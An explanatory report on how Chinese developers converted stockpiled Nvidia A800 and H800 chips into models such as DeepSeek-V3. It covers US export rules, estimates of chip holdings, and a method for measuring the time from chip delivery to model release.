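# How quickly Chinese AI developers turned stockpiled Nvidia chips into leading models

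## The chips and the export rules that set the deadlines

Between 2021 and October 2023, Chinese technology companies bought large numbers of data-centre chips from Nvidia, the American firm whose processors most AI developers use to train their models. The United States restricted Nvidia's leading chips in the second half of 2022 and, a year later, the versions that Nvidia had made for China in response. Chinese buyers kept the chips they had already received and went on training models. The best documented of those models is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, more than a year after Nvidia had to stop shipping the type of chip used to train it. The conversion time is the time from the delivery of a set of chips to the public release of a model trained on them. It influences how soon an export rule affects the models that Chinese developers release,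 and how soon a new supply of chips could lead to new models.

### What a training chip does

Graphics processing units, or GPUs, were originally made for drawing images. They do many small calculations at once, which suits AI because its core computations are multiplications of matrices and vectors, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, software gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text.

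Each multiplication or addition in training is one FLOP (floating-point operation), and a model's training compute is the total number of them. Engineers rate a chip in teraFLOPS, or trillions of operations per second. The rating depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Chips calculate faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit numbers, which take up twice the memory, and AI training works despite the lower precision.

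One chip is nowhere near enough to train a leading model. Developers report the size of a training run in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites DeepSeek's own figure of 2,788,000 GPU-hours for V3, which would take a single chip about 318 years. A single chip also has too little memory. The common versions of Nvidia's leading chips of 2020 and 2022 hold 80 gigabytes, while a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, before counting the working data that training also needs.

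Developers therefore link thousands of chips and divide the model and the text among them. At every step the chips exchange partial results and corrections, and a chip waiting for data does no useful arithmetic. The links between chips are called the interconnect, and their speed, measured in gigabytes per second (GB/s), matters as well as the speed of the arithmetic.

Because of this waiting, and for other reasons such as breakdowns, no training run reaches the advertised speed of its chips. The share that it does reach is its utilisation. The quantities fit together in one line:

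training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

A chip with a peak of 300 teraFLOPS, running at 40% utilisation, performs about 4.3 × 10¹⁷ operations in an hour. For a model that needs a fixed amount of compute, a developer can shorten the run with more chips, faster chips or better utilisation. Slow links between chips mostly reduce utilisation. Dividing GPU-hours by the number of chips gives the length of the run, so 2,000 chips complete a million GPU-hours in 500 hours, or about three weeks.

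A training run has two parts. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns from a huge amount of text. Post-training is a set of shorter stages that shape how the model behaves and reasons. A developer has to finish both before releasing a model for general use.

### The licence notice of August 2022

Nvidia released the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022. Chinese companies could buy the A100 without a licence until 26 August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia that any further export of the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China, including Hong Kong, would need one. The requirement took effect immediately, according to the Nvidia filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*.

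The law firm newsletter *Trade Matters* (Lowenstein Sandler, 2022) identifies this as an "is informed" letter, a seldom-used instrument with which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require a licence for a particular company's exports. The requirement was not yet a published rule. Nvidia warned investors that it could lose up to $400 million in sales (McGregor, 2022, *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*). The government soon allowed Nvidia to continue developing the H100, support American customers of the A100 until 1 March 2023, and handle orders through its Hong Kong facility (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*). Sales to customers in China still needed a licence.

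Chinese buyers therefore had no notice period in which to rush orders through. Without a licence, a company's legal supply of A100s was limited to what it had received by late August. The H100 had not yet gone on sale, and CSIS notes that it has never been legally available in China.

Besides the two named chips, the letter covered any future Nvidia chip that equalled or beat the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip link speed, as ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reported. The rule that followed six weeks later included the same double condition.

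### The rule of 7 October 2022 and the chips made to fit it

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its general rule on 7 October 2022, and the part on chips took effect on 21 October. At a public briefing that month, the Bureau (2022) described the aim as keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips, whereas earlier policy had sought only a relative advantage. The Bureau would review most licence applications under a presumption of denial.

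The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) defined a restricted chip by two tests, and a chip had to meet both:

- its links to other chips could carry 600 GB/s or more, counting both directions; and
- its arithmetic score, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

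A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The score uses the highest speed the manufacturer advertises. The A100 and the H100 met both the score test and the link-speed test. A chip with the same arithmetic speed but links slower than 600 GB/s met only the score test, so Nvidia could still sell it to China without a licence under this rule.

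Government sources told CSIS that they had expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a much weaker Nvidia chip from 2017, and had assumed that a new chip that met only one of the rule's two tests would take the usual several years to develop. They had overlooked how Nvidia deals with manufacturing defects, which are common. Each chip contains spare components and small electrical fuses, and Nvidia can blow a fuse after manufacture to switch off a faulty part. Industry sources told CSIS that Nvidia made the A800 by using these fuses to slow the links of finished A100s without reducing their processing power. A software setting that a buyer could reverse would probably not have been enough, because the rule covered chips that were "programmable to have" the faster links.

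*Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (Hetzner, 2023) dates this solution to November 2022, within weeks of the rule. The H800, the equivalent version of the H100, followed in March 2023. According to CSIS, it took some light re-engineering. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe both chips as basically identical to the originals apart from slower links and, in the H800, weaker 64-bit arithmetic. The weaker arithmetic affected AI developers very little, since 64-bit precision serves scientific computing and training relies on much shorter numbers.

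Nvidia's chips compare as follows against the two tests in the 2022 export rule. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, for China after the next rule, issued in October 2023.

| Chip | Launch | Arithmetic score (4,800 = 300 teraFLOPS at 16 bits) | Link speed | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,800 or more | 600 GB/s or more | Launch to 26 August 2022 |
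| H100 | 2022 | 4,800 or more | 600 GB/s or more | Never |
| A800 | November 2022 | Same as A100 | Below 600 GB/s | Launch to 23 October 2023 |
| H800 | March 2023 | Nearly the same as H100 | Below 600 GB/s | Launch to 23 October 2023 |
| H20 | After the October 2023 rule | About 15% of H800 | No limit under the 2023 rule | From launch, until later rules changed the terms |

The H20's arithmetic score was 15% of the H800's, based on two ratios in Del Sozzo and colleagues. Nvidia's most powerful chip of 2025 had 23.6 times the score of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the best chip exportable under the 2022 rule, which was in effect the H800. Dividing 3.54 by 23.6 gives 15%.

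So for most of a year Chinese companies could legally buy close to the best training hardware in the world, with one handicap that careful software could partly offset. Buyers seem to have thought the handicap was small. The Information, cited by CSIS, reported that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling of the originals while the A800 and H800 were on sale.

### The rule of 17 October 2023 and its early start

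Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but it took another ten months to act. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a revised rule. Its release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), stated that link speed would no longer count. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to make a data-centre chip subject to licence, so slowing the links of an A100 or H100 no longer avoided the requirement.

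The Bureau also tried to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, each scoring below 4,800, into an equally powerful system. Export Compliance Daily reported that the rule therefore also covered chips scoring 1,600 or more if their "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area, was high enough. The 2022 rule had applied to shipments into China, but the new one required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, which closed the route through foreign subsidiaries.

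Nvidia (2023) told investors the same day that the rule covered the A100, A800, H100 and H800, among other products, and would take effect thirty days after publication. The effective date was 16 November in the Bureau's press release and 17 November in the published text. Either way, buyers appeared to have about a month. Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to bring forward some deliveries meant for 2024, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Lim (2023), *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*.

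The government cut the one-month delay to six days. On 23 October it told Nvidia that the requirement applied immediately to data-centre products with a score of 4,800 or more, according to the company filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs*. Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reported the same change.

None of these accounts explains why the government hurried, but in the new rule the Bureau of Industry and Security responded to companies that had complained that the 2022 rule took effect too quickly. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argued that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. A month of open sales of the A800 and H800 would have carried a similar risk on a smaller scale.

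Nvidia's data-centre sales to China "declined significantly" soon after the new deadline, in the quarter that began at the end of October 2023. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* attributed the decline to the licensing requirements.

For the A800 and H800, pre-control stock means the chips that a buyer received before the rule barred them on 23 October 2023. Any later chips came under licence or through smuggling. DeepSeek reported training V3 on H800s. If those chips were all pre-control stock, they reached the company between March and October 2023, and the model came out 14 to 21 months later. Del Sozzo and colleagues mention reports that DeepSeek relied on a few thousand H800s, and even 2,000 would finish the training run's 2,788,000 GPU-hours in 58 days. That leaves at least twelve months that the training run does not explain.

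## What was ordered, what arrived and who held it

Four companies much bigger than DeepSeek placed the largest known orders for A800s and H800s: Baidu, which runs a search engine; ByteDance, which owns TikTok; Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat; and Alibaba, an e-commerce company with a large cloud business. Precise sales figures for the two chips are not available, according to CSIS, but press reports of orders, Nvidia's revenue, analysts' estimates and the buyers' own statements give a rough picture of what these companies held when open sales stopped on 23 October 2023. The most widely repeated figure is $5 billion of orders, but many of those chips never reached China.

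Chinese companies began buying Nvidia chips before the export controls. According to *Financial Times* reporting cited by CSIS, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, and only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many chips. That suggests the five companies held at least 50,000 leading chips before the licence notice of August 2022. Demand rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and Chinese companies set out to build their own language models.

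### Orders worth $5 billion

In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips. According to the summary in Data Center Dynamics (2023), $1 billion worth were due in 2023, including about 100,000 A800s, and the rest in 2024. The 2023 order works out at roughly $10,000 per A800. ByteDance had ordered almost 70,000 A800s for 2024, at about $700 million, and already had 10,000 Nvidia GPUs.

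The evidence was better for 2023 than for 2024. JW Insights (2023) reported that multiple people familiar with the matter described the 2023 orders to the newspaper, while the $4 billion figure for 2024 came from two people close to Nvidia. Nvidia declined to comment, and the four buyers did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to Inquirer's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023). Yicai's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* did carry a general remark from Nvidia that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months in advance. The remark did not confirm the $5 billion total, but it helps explain how orders for 2024 could be four times as large as those for 2023.

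The summaries of the report don't break down the 2024 orders, apart from ByteDance's $700 million. At $10,000 each, $4 billion would have bought 400,000 A800s. The actual number of chips was probably lower, since the orders may well have included the newer and more expensive H800.

The companies ordered so far ahead partly because they feared a further ban. In late June 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US government was considering new curbs, which could include the A800. *Four Chinese Internet Giants Said to Order $5 Billion of Nvidia Chips* (Li, 2023) describes how this report set off a rush among Chinese companies that were already expanding their AI work.

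In June 2023 the Chinese outlet LatePost had reported that ByteDance had ordered more than $1 billion of Nvidia GPUs that year. LatePost added that this could equal all of Nvidia's commercial GPU orders in China in 2022, as Li recounts. ByteDance's orders alone would then use up the $1 billion that the *Financial Times* reported for all four companies in 2023. The two reports are consistent if LatePost counted orders by the date ByteDance placed them and the *Financial Times* counted them by the date Nvidia would deliver. Most of ByteDance's $1 billion could then be the $700 million of A800s it ordered for 2024.

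The types of chip are harder to reconcile. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI* (2023) described the purchase as about 100,000 chips, a mix of H800s and of A100s that ByteDance had ordered before August 2022. Those A100 orders do not belong in a total for 2023, so at least part of that description is wrong. The article also said that the $1 billion might refer to orders rather than deliveries, and that Nvidia had started making the H800 only in March. Both reports give about 100,000 chips for $1 billion, but one figure is for ByteDance alone and the other is for all four companies, so adding them together would probably count some chips twice.

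### What had arrived by October 2023

The best account of deliveries is a *Wall Street Journal* report of 31 October 2023, reprinted in full in World Trade Scanner's *Nvidia’s $5 Billion of China Orders in Limbo After Latest U.S. Curbs* (2023). According to the report, Nvidia had finished its 2023 deliveries to China, but large companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu had further orders for 2024, which one person familiar with the matter put at more than $5 billion. Nvidia would have to cancel these orders unless it obtained export licences.

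The two figures of about $5 billion cover different periods. The *Financial Times* figure from August was the total for 2023 and 2024, while the *Journal* figure from October was for 2024 alone. The 2024 figure may have risen from $4 billion to more than $5 billion because companies placed new orders in the autumn, or because the *Journal*'s source counted more companies than the original four. Lim's article opens with planned deliveries "this year", but the rest of it makes clear that the orders at risk were for 2024.

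Together, the two reports imply that only about a fifth of the $5 billion reported in August went to chips that reached China. The sources described deliveries of about 100,000 A800s to the four companies. Dividing the whole $5 billion by $10,000 per chip would overstate that number at 500,000.

Nvidia may have delivered a few of the 2024 chips early, since it had six days to do so before the government's letter of 23 October. The *Journal* gave no figure for early deliveries, but reported that Nvidia had stopped taking new Chinese orders for its advanced chips.

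In the weeks before the October rule, some Chinese companies looked for a way around it by talking to Nvidia about buying more L40S chips. Nvidia had made the L40S available in August, and it is better suited to running finished models than to training them. The rule covered the L40S as well.

The *Journal*'s sources also said that Nvidia had not prioritized making A800s and H800s in 2023 and had intended to sell more of them in 2024. If so, the rule took effect just before supply was due to grow several times over. The orders that Nvidia could no longer fill were worth at least four times as much as those the *Financial Times* had listed for 2023. Chinese developers afterwards trained on a stock that was large but much smaller than they had planned for.

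### Nvidia's revenue from China

The $1 billion for 2023 understates everything China bought because it covers only four companies and one type of chip. CSIS puts Nvidia's disclosed sales to China at more than $9 billion between 31 October 2022 and 31 October 2023, which was almost the whole period in which Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 there. The $9 billion is therefore close to a ceiling on what Chinese customers paid Nvidia directly for those chips.

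Actual spending on these chips was lower, by an unknown amount. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS study, cautions that the total includes chips that few customers used for AI. For example, Nvidia's Chinese revenue includes sales of graphics cards for video games and professional design work.

CSIS breaks the revenue down by billing location, which is where the customer receives the invoice and not necessarily where the goods go. Singapore, an extreme case, accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue by billing location in a later financial year but only 2% by shipping destination. The $9 billion might therefore exclude purchases that Chinese companies made through foreign subsidiaries, and might include hardware that was billed to China but ended up in other countries.

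Legal sales are a reasonable guide to the stock up to the rule, because smuggling probably added little to it. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, and its industry sources said the large operations dated from early 2024.

The sales figures are also a clue to when the chips arrived. Nvidia's data-centre business had worldwide revenue of about $22 billion over the four quarters it had reported by the time of the *Journal* article. In the next quarter alone, August to October 2023, revenue was $14.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* (2023). If sales to China grew similarly, a large share of the pre-control stock arrived in the last few months before the deadline. For many H800s, the conversion time would then start in late summer or autumn 2023, well after the chip's launch in March.

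### Estimates by buyer

Omdia, a market research firm, estimated how many chips of the Hopper generation each large customer received in 2023. Hopper is Nvidia's name for the family that includes the H100, the H800 and the later H20. Wallstreetcn's *Who grabbed the most NVIDIA GPUs this year?* (2023) reports the following figures:

| Buyer | Chips in 2023 (Omdia estimate) | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 150,000 | H100 |
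| Meta | 150,000 | H100 |
| Google, Amazon, Oracle | 50,000 each | H100 |
| Tencent | 50,000 | H800 |
| CoreWeave, an American cloud start-up | 40,000 | H100 |
| Baidu | 30,000 | H800 |
| Alibaba | 25,000 | H800 |

By these figures, Tencent received as many Hopper chips as Google or Amazon, though Google also trains on its own chips. The three Chinese companies together received 105,000, about a third as many as Microsoft and Meta combined. Wallstreetcn gives no number for ByteDance, which was probably one of the largest Chinese buyers.

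News outlets disagreed about the period these estimates cover. The Tom's Hardware article on Nvidia's third quarter set them beside Omdia's figure of nearly half a million A100s and H100s sold in that quarter, implying that buyers had received all the chips within three months. TechSpot's *Server shipments for 2023 are down but revenue is growing* (2023) described the American figures as the number of chips that buyers would receive by the end of 2023. The annual reading, which Wallstreetcn also used, is more plausible. Shipments to China stopped in October, however, so the Chinese figures would be too high if Omdia had assumed that H800s would keep arriving until December. The stoppage would not affect the figures if Nvidia had already finished its 2023 deliveries by October, as the *Journal* reported.

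The Information, an American technology news site, showed Omdia's chart of estimates to chip experts and people who build AI systems, who thought it looked "directionally accurate". Their view is a reason to believe the ranking and the rough scale, but it doesn't establish whether Tencent had 40,000 H800s or 60,000.

Another research firm, TrendForce, estimated that ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent would together take about 6.3% of the world's shipments of high-end AI servers in 2023, and possibly less than 4% in 2024 (TechPowerUp, 2023). TrendForce counted servers rather than chips, and included servers with chips from other makers such as AMD, so its percentages can't be converted precisely into a number of H800s. The estimate still supports the view that the four companies were sizeable customers but bought far less than their American rivals.

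Delivery queues help explain why some Chinese companies did better than others. Late in 2023 Omdia put the wait for a server with H100s at 36 to 52 weeks. If the H800 had also taken at least 36 weeks, a company would have had to order by about mid-February 2023, before the chip's launch, to receive it by 23 October. Some orders were clearly filled faster, because H800s did arrive in quantity, but a company that waited until the summer to order was at serious risk of getting nothing. Being an early customer was therefore valuable to Tencent.

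The A800 and H800 figures concern different chips, so in principle they can be added. About 100,000 A800s for the four companies and 105,000 H800s for three of them make 205,000. This total is rough because it combines an order reported in August with an estimate from the end of the year, and the confusion over ByteDance's purchases suggests that press accounts sometimes named the wrong chip.

A stock of 205,000 chips is compatible with the $9 billion that Nvidia billed to China, but a considerably larger stock would be too. The A800s cost about $1 billion. If large customers paid twice as much for an H800 as for an A800, which is only an assumption, the H800s cost about $2.1 billion. Together, the two would then make up about a third of the $9 billion, and the rest could have come from other products and other customers.

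Even so, the stock was far larger than some later models needed. By Omdia's estimate, Tencent alone had 25 times the 2,000 H800s that could complete DeepSeek-V3's training run in about two months. A shortage of chips in the country as a whole is therefore very unlikely to have delayed a model of that size.

Omdia's estimates for 2024 are much higher. Fortune (2024) reported that Tencent and ByteDance had each bought roughly 230,000 Hopper chips that year. These estimates are not directly comparable with the figures above because Nvidia's Hopper chip for the Chinese market was by then the weaker H20.

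### What dealers charged

Smaller companies generally could not negotiate with Nvidia and had to buy from dealers. Li collected Chinese press reports of dealers' prices in the summer of 2023. In the first half of July, a dealer told *The Paper*, a Chinese digital newspaper, that A800s cost a little over RMB 100,000 each in large orders and at least RMB 110,000 in small ones, or roughly $14,000 to $15,000 at about 7.2 yuan to the dollar. The dealer said prices had risen 20% to 30% in about a week because news of a possible ban had made everyone reluctant to sell.

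The price before that rise works out to about $11,000 to $13,000. This is close to the $10,000 that the large companies paid, based on the *Financial Times* figures, and makes that figure more credible.

By late July the Chinese outlet Tencent Tech News reported prices of RMB 250,000 or 300,000 for an A800 or H800, and in some cases RMB 500,000, or nearly $70,000. These prices can't be compared directly with those in the earlier report, because they mix the A800 with the more powerful H800. Even so, dealers were charging several times what Nvidia's direct customers had paid for an A800, months before the government announced the new rule.

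ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly negotiated directly with Nvidia because Chinese distributors could not handle such large orders, according to the Tom's Hardware article on ByteDance. An industry insider told Tencent Tech News that it made a difference whether a company dealt with Nvidia's China office or spoke to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in the United States. Even the big internet firms depended on their existing relationship with Nvidia to stockpile chips.

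High dealer prices are a sign that chips were scarce for buyers without such a relationship, but they are weak evidence of what a typical chip in the stock had cost. The resale market does mean that some chips changed hands inside China after import. A start-up could have bought an A800 in late July that had entered the country in January, and would then have started using it half a year after it became available in China.

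### What the companies told investors

In November 2023, within weeks of the new rule, investment analysts asked Tencent and Baidu how long their chips would last. Both answered in terms of time or models, and neither gave a number of chips.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in China and had been the first to order H800s. According to the transcript in Alpha Spread's *Tencent Holdings Ltd*, he expected the stock to support its language model, Hunyuan, for "at least a couple more generations". The ban would hurt Tencent's ability to rent out AI chips through its cloud service. To stretch the stock, the company would try to move inference (running finished models) to weaker chips and keep most of its best chips for training. It would also look for Chinese suppliers.

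Tencent's accounts support the claim of heavy buying. Its operating capital expenditure, which excludes construction, was RMB 6.6 billion (about $900 million) from July to September 2023, more than five times the figure for the same quarter of 2022. The company attributed the rise to GPUs and servers. If all of it had gone on the 50,000 H800s in Omdia's estimate, each chip would have cost about $18,000. The comparison is rough, because Tencent bought chips in other quarters and the sum also covers ordinary servers, but the spending and the estimate are at least of the same order of magnitude. The timing also fits with large deliveries in the last months before the deadline.

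Tencent had enough chips for Hunyuan but wanted more. Its finance chief, John Lo, told analysts that operating capital expenditure in 2024 would stay at about 3% to 3.5% of revenue, and could rise by another 1% of revenue if the company could get more GPUs. At that quarter's rate of revenue, Tencent was apparently ready to spend about RMB 6 billion more a year on chips, roughly what it had spent on all its servers and GPUs in the third quarter.

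Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, gave a similar answer on 21 November. In the *BIDU Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), he said the company had "a substantial reserve of AI chips" that would let it keep improving its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for the next year or two. He said the restrictions would have a limited effect in the near term, but expected that they would inevitably affect the pace of AI development in China in the long run. Three months earlier, a Baidu employee had told the *Financial Times* that the company could not train any large language model without these Nvidia chips.

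A working H800 can train one model after another, so a stock that "lasts" two years will not be used up when they end. The executives presumably meant that the stock would be big enough for their planned training runs, until competition required larger runs or the chips had to serve growing numbers of users. Their estimates therefore depended on plans that nobody outside the companies could see.

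Both men also had reason to sound calm, since they were speaking to investors soon after bad news. Robin Li even presented the restrictions as an advantage, saying that other Chinese companies faced the same shortage and that many would give up training their own models and build on Baidu's. Alibaba was more pessimistic that month. Fortune (2023) reported that it shelved a plan to spin off its cloud business and blamed uncertainty over the US export controls.

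Smaller firms had stockpiled too. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the start-up 01.AI, said that his company had enough chips for the next 18 months, according to Bloomberg (2023). An analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, citing a meeting with the short-video company Kuaishou, wrote in a September 2023 note that it had 10,000 A800s. This is more direct evidence than a market estimate but less direct than a public statement.

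### Holdings by company

The table lists the main figures for individual companies, and its last row gives the order for four companies reported by the *Financial Times*. Adding up the rows would be misleading, because some overlap and some cover orders that Nvidia could not fill.

| Company | Chips | What the figure counts | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 50,000 H800s | Shipments in 2023 | Analyst estimate (Omdia, via Wallstreetcn) |
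| Tencent | Enough for at least two more generations of Hunyuan | Stock in November 2023 | Company statement |
| Baidu | 30,000 H800s | Shipments in 2023 | Analyst estimate (Omdia, via Wallstreetcn) |
| Baidu | Enough for one to two years | Stock in November 2023 | Company statement |
| Alibaba | 25,000 H800s | Shipments in 2023 | Analyst estimate (Omdia, via Wallstreetcn) |
| ByteDance | At least 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, type unknown | Stock in August 2023 | Press report (*Financial Times*, via Li) |
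| ByteDance | Almost 70,000 A800s | Order for 2024; the October 2023 rule stopped delivery of all but any early shipments | Press report (*Financial Times*, via Data Center Dynamics) |
| Kuaishou | 10,000 A800s | Stock in September 2023 | Analyst note citing the company (Morningstar, via Bloomberg) |
| 01.AI | Enough for 18 months | Stock in 2023 | Company statement (via Bloomberg) |
| High-Flyer | More than 10,000 A100s | Stock in mid-2022 | Press report (*Financial Times*, via CSIS) |
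| Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba together | About 100,000 A800s | Order for 2023, apparently complete by October | Press report (*Financial Times*, via Data Center Dynamics) |

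## How to measure the time from chip to model

Public evidence gives a rough count of the chips that Chinese companies held in October 2023, but almost no arrival dates for particular chips. Any estimate of the time from chip to model therefore depends on which start and end events a researcher chooses and how they handle the missing dates.

### Six dates

Six dates mark the passage from a purchase of chips to a public model:

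1. Order: the buyer commits to the purchase.
2. Delivery: the chips reach the buyer's data centre.
3. Working cluster: the buyer has linked the chips and can run one large training job across them.
4. Start of run: pretraining of the model begins.
5. End of run: pretraining finishes, and post-training follows.
6. Release: the public can use or download the model.

The conversion time runs from the delivery of the chips to the release of the model. Delivery is a better starting point than the order because an export rule stops deliveries, and the Chinese orders for 2024 that Nvidia could not fill produced no models. Release is a better end point than the end of training because outsiders can then use and test the model, and the release date is nearly always public. If chips arrive in batches, the conversion time starts on the day the buyer has enough of them to train the model.

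The measured time depends heavily on which dates are used. A hypothetical company orders 2,500 chips in week 0, receives them in week 26 and has a working cluster in week 34. It starts its training run in week 52, finishes in week 62 and releases the model in week 74. The release comes 74 weeks after the order and 22 weeks after the start of the run. The conversion time, from delivery to release, is 48 weeks.

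Developers' own statements are often unclear about the time from chip to model. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, allowed credit for a "development duration" that covered either training alone or training and later safety testing, provided the developer made clear which. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, uses a stricter definition that requires both elapsed time and hardware hours. Neither definition requires the date the chips arrived.

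### Bounds on the delivery date

The date a cluster began operating would be a reasonable substitute for the delivery date, but it is hard to find. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of 500 large AI clusters but could not reliably determine when each began operating, so they mostly used the date of the first public report. They expected that date to be a few weeks to a few months late, which would make the time from cluster to model release look too short.

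Hardly any record exists of the chips made for China. The confirmed clusters in the dataset contain about 2,000 A800s and H800s, or about 1% of the more than 200,000 that Pilz and colleagues estimate Chinese companies imported. Their estimate assumes that all $5 billion of orders arrived. Some did not, but adding the reported A800 orders to Omdia's H800 estimates happens to give a similar total. Chinese announcements often leave out the type and number of chips, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies may want to avoid the attention of US regulators even when they imported their chips legally.

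If the chips' arrival date is unknown, the dates of their launch in China and of the US ban on their sale can be used to set limits on the conversion time. The chips cannot have arrived before their launch, so the longest possible conversion time is the time from launch to the model's release. If they were bought legally, they arrived no later than the ban, so the shortest is the time from the ban to the release. The H800 launched in March 2023, and the US government barred its sale on 23 October 2023. A model trained on H800s and released at the end of June 2024 would therefore have a conversion time of 8 to 15 months. The same calculation gave 14 to 21 months for DeepSeek-V3.

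The gap between the two bounds is always how long the chip was on sale. That is about seven months for the H800, eleven for the A800 and more than two years for the A100, so the method is much more precise for the H800 than for the A100. A dated report of a company's stock can narrow the range, but such reports are rare. High-Flyer reportedly held 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, which raises the lower bound by only about two months.

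The second date doesn't help if a developer released its model before the chip was barred. The conversion time must still be at least as long as the training run, because the chips had to be in place when the run began.

Researchers who need a single acquisition date have to assume one. For its cost estimates, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) assumes that developers acquired chips at least 90 days after launch. Removing that minimum and slightly changing the assumed start of training lowered the estimated costs by 4% on average. Extending the minimum to 180 days, again with a change to the start of training, raised them by 10%. Errors of that size are tolerable in a cost estimate, but the assumed date would matter much more in measuring conversion time, because moving acquisition three months later shortens the result by three months.

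The upper bound is fairly safe for chips inside China, but the lower bound fails if the developer obtained its chips after the cut-off, most obviously through smuggling. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* cites reports that smugglers brought tens to hundreds of thousands of American AI chips into China in 2024. Legally imported chips can cause the same problem if a dealer resold them after the cut-off. A developer that bought second-hand H800s in June 2024 and released a model in December would have a conversion time of six months, but the method would give a minimum of about 14 months.

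A developer might also misreport its chips. Allen told Congress that if DeepSeek admitted training its models on H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell to China, it would be confessing to activity illegal under US law. Any Chinese developer that trained on H100s therefore has a reason to name the H800 instead, and the bounds would then be based on the wrong chip.

Rented chips don't fit the method well either. The cloud company may take delivery long before the developer rents the chips, so the developer's clock should start with the rental. If the chips are in a third country, the dates of legal sale to China don't apply to them.

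### Calculating the length of a run

Outsiders can often estimate how long the run itself took, even when the developer has not published its dates. The calculation takes two steps. The first gives the training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. A model's active parameters are those it uses to process each token. An ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token, but many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of them at a time.

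*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains where the 6 comes from. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per active parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation.

The second step rearranges the earlier formula for training compute to give the time:

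run length in seconds = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the weak point of the estimate because developers rarely publish it. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, so a guess could be wrong by a factor of three, which would make the calculated run length wrong by the same factor.

The invented company's chips each have a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the same as an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 2,500 of them perform 10¹⁸ operations per second. The company wants a model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens:

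- Training compute: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Run length: 6 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 6 million seconds, or about ten weeks.

With 5,000 chips, the run would take about five weeks. The table shows how this would change each interval if everything else stayed the same. All the numbers are invented.

| Interval | Weeks with 2,500 chips | Weeks with 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Order to release | 74 | 69 |
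| Delivery to release (conversion time) | 48 | 43 |
| Working cluster to release | 40 | 35 |
| Start of run to release | 22 | 17 |
| Start of run to end of run | 10 | 5 |

Doubling the chips halves the training run but shortens the conversion time by only about 10%. Extra chips could never bring it below 38 weeks, because the other stages would take just as long. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, since a larger cluster takes longer to assemble and may run at lower utilisation. The company might also prefer to keep the ten-week run and use the extra chips to train a model with twice the compute, which would give it a better model in the same time.

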